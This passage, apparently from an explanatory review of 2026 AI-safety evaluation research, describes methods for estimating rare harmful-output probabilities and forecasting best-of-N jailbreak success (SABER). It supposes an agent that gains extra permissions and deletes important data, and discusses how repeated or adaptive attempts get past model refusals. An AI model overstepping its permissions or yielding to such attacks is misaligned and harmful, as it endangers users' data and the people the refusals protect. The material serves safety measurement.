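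The smallest of these estimates are hard to trust because Angell and colleagues checked the method against samples of 10,000 answers, which are too small to confirm a probability of 10^-12. Estimates can be too low if the steered model seldom writes some type of harmful answer that the original would. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so an outside tester can't use it on most commercial models.

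Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability of much rarer events in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. Their method also fixes the prompt, but it retrains the model so that the rare event becomes common, then reweights the resulting answers in the usual way. A penalty discourages the retrained model from producing the event in only a few ways, because the estimate would then miss the others.

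Steering needs some examples of the bad behaviour, which may be almost impossible to obtain if the behaviour is rare enough. Yang and colleagues instead use a surrogate, a quantity that rises as the model gets closer to the event. For example, if the event is an agent gaining extra permissions and deleting important data, the surrogate could be the probability of issuing a delete command, even though many delete commands are harmless. A separate yes-or-no test still determines whether the event happened, so an imprecise surrogate mainly wastes samples. A surrogate that misses some routes to the event is more serious because it can make the estimate far too low.

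They tested more than 300 events with probabilities as low as 10^-9 on two models, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. In the setting that was easiest to check, the presence of certain tokens, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events between 10^-7 and 10^-9, even with retraining included. After retraining the smaller model, 128 samples were enough for an estimate that was usually within a factor of about 16 of the true value. That estimate is rough, but 128 ordinary samples would almost certainly not include such an event even once.

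Yang and colleagues chose these small models and artificial events because they could determine the true probabilities independently. No such check would be available for a real safety failure in a large model. The weights of the sampled answers might look stable even when an unsampled route to the failure accounts for most of the risk, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the observed weights can't rule this out.

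None of the estimates so far comes with a guarantee. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) gives a guaranteed lower bound on the probability that a model answers a fixed prompt harmfully, but no guaranteed upper bound. A model's possible answers form a tree that branches at every token, and the model assigns an exact probability to each branch. The method searches this tree for harmful answers and adds up the probabilities of those it finds. The total can't exceed the true probability of a harmful answer, even if the search misses most of the harmful answers.

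With a budget of 1,000 tokens, this gave lower bounds of up to about 10^-6, while ordinary sampling with the same budget found no harmful answers. Some of the bounds were as low as 10^-34. A bound that small proves the model can fail, but doesn't show that anyone will ever see a failure.

A developer who wants to show that a model is safe needs an upper bound, which Nazeri and colleagues get from ordinary sampling with a standard exact interval. Their upper limits were between 0.04 and 0.28, because 1,000 tokens are enough for only about a dozen answers in some settings. With no failures in n answers, the limit is about 3.7/n at their confidence level, so reaching 10^-6 takes about 3.7 million answers to a single prompt. Both bounds also depend on the test for harm. In three of the four experiments, the test checked whether the answer contained certain words, and an answer can contain them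 without being useful to anyone.

### Forecasting an attacker's repeated attempts

In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who makes N attempts at each harmful request on a list. Every attempt may use a newly disguised version of the request and gets a new answer, so the prompt and the answer are both random. Their method, SABER, uses a much smaller number of attempts, n, to forecast the share of requests that would succeed at least once in N attempts.

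Some requests are easier to get past a model than others. SABER describes this variation with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. One of its two parameters, α, depends on how many requests have a very low chance of success. For large N, this leads to the forecast

share succeeding in N attempts ≈ 1 − (share failing in n attempts) × (n/N)^α.

Suppose 60% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.4. The forecast for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.4, or about 84%. If every request were equally easy, the figure would be 99.99%, because nearly all of the remaining requests would succeed in the next 900 attempts. But the requests that fail the first 100 attempts are mostly the hard ones, so assuming equal difficulty exaggerates the risk.

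When SABER used 100 attempts to forecast results at 1,000, it was off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the simple method it replaces. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25 instead of 1.66.) The experiments also showed that first-attempt success is a poor guide to which attack is most dangerous. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes superficial changes to the text succeeded less often on the first attempt than a more sophisticated one, but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

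The beta distribution assumes that the model would answer every request given enough attempts, so longer forecasts always rise towards 100%. In the example, the forecast reaches 99% after about a million attempts. If the model would never answer a tenth of the requests, the true share could never pass 90%, but the first 100 attempts might not reveal the difference. Feng and colleagues also note that a fitted curve applies only to the requests, attack, model and judge used to produce it.

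SABER treats each attempt on a request as independent, which suits an attacker who runs the same program thousands of times. An attacker who reads each refusal and changes approach isn't drawing from a fixed distribution, and may succeed much sooner than forecast.
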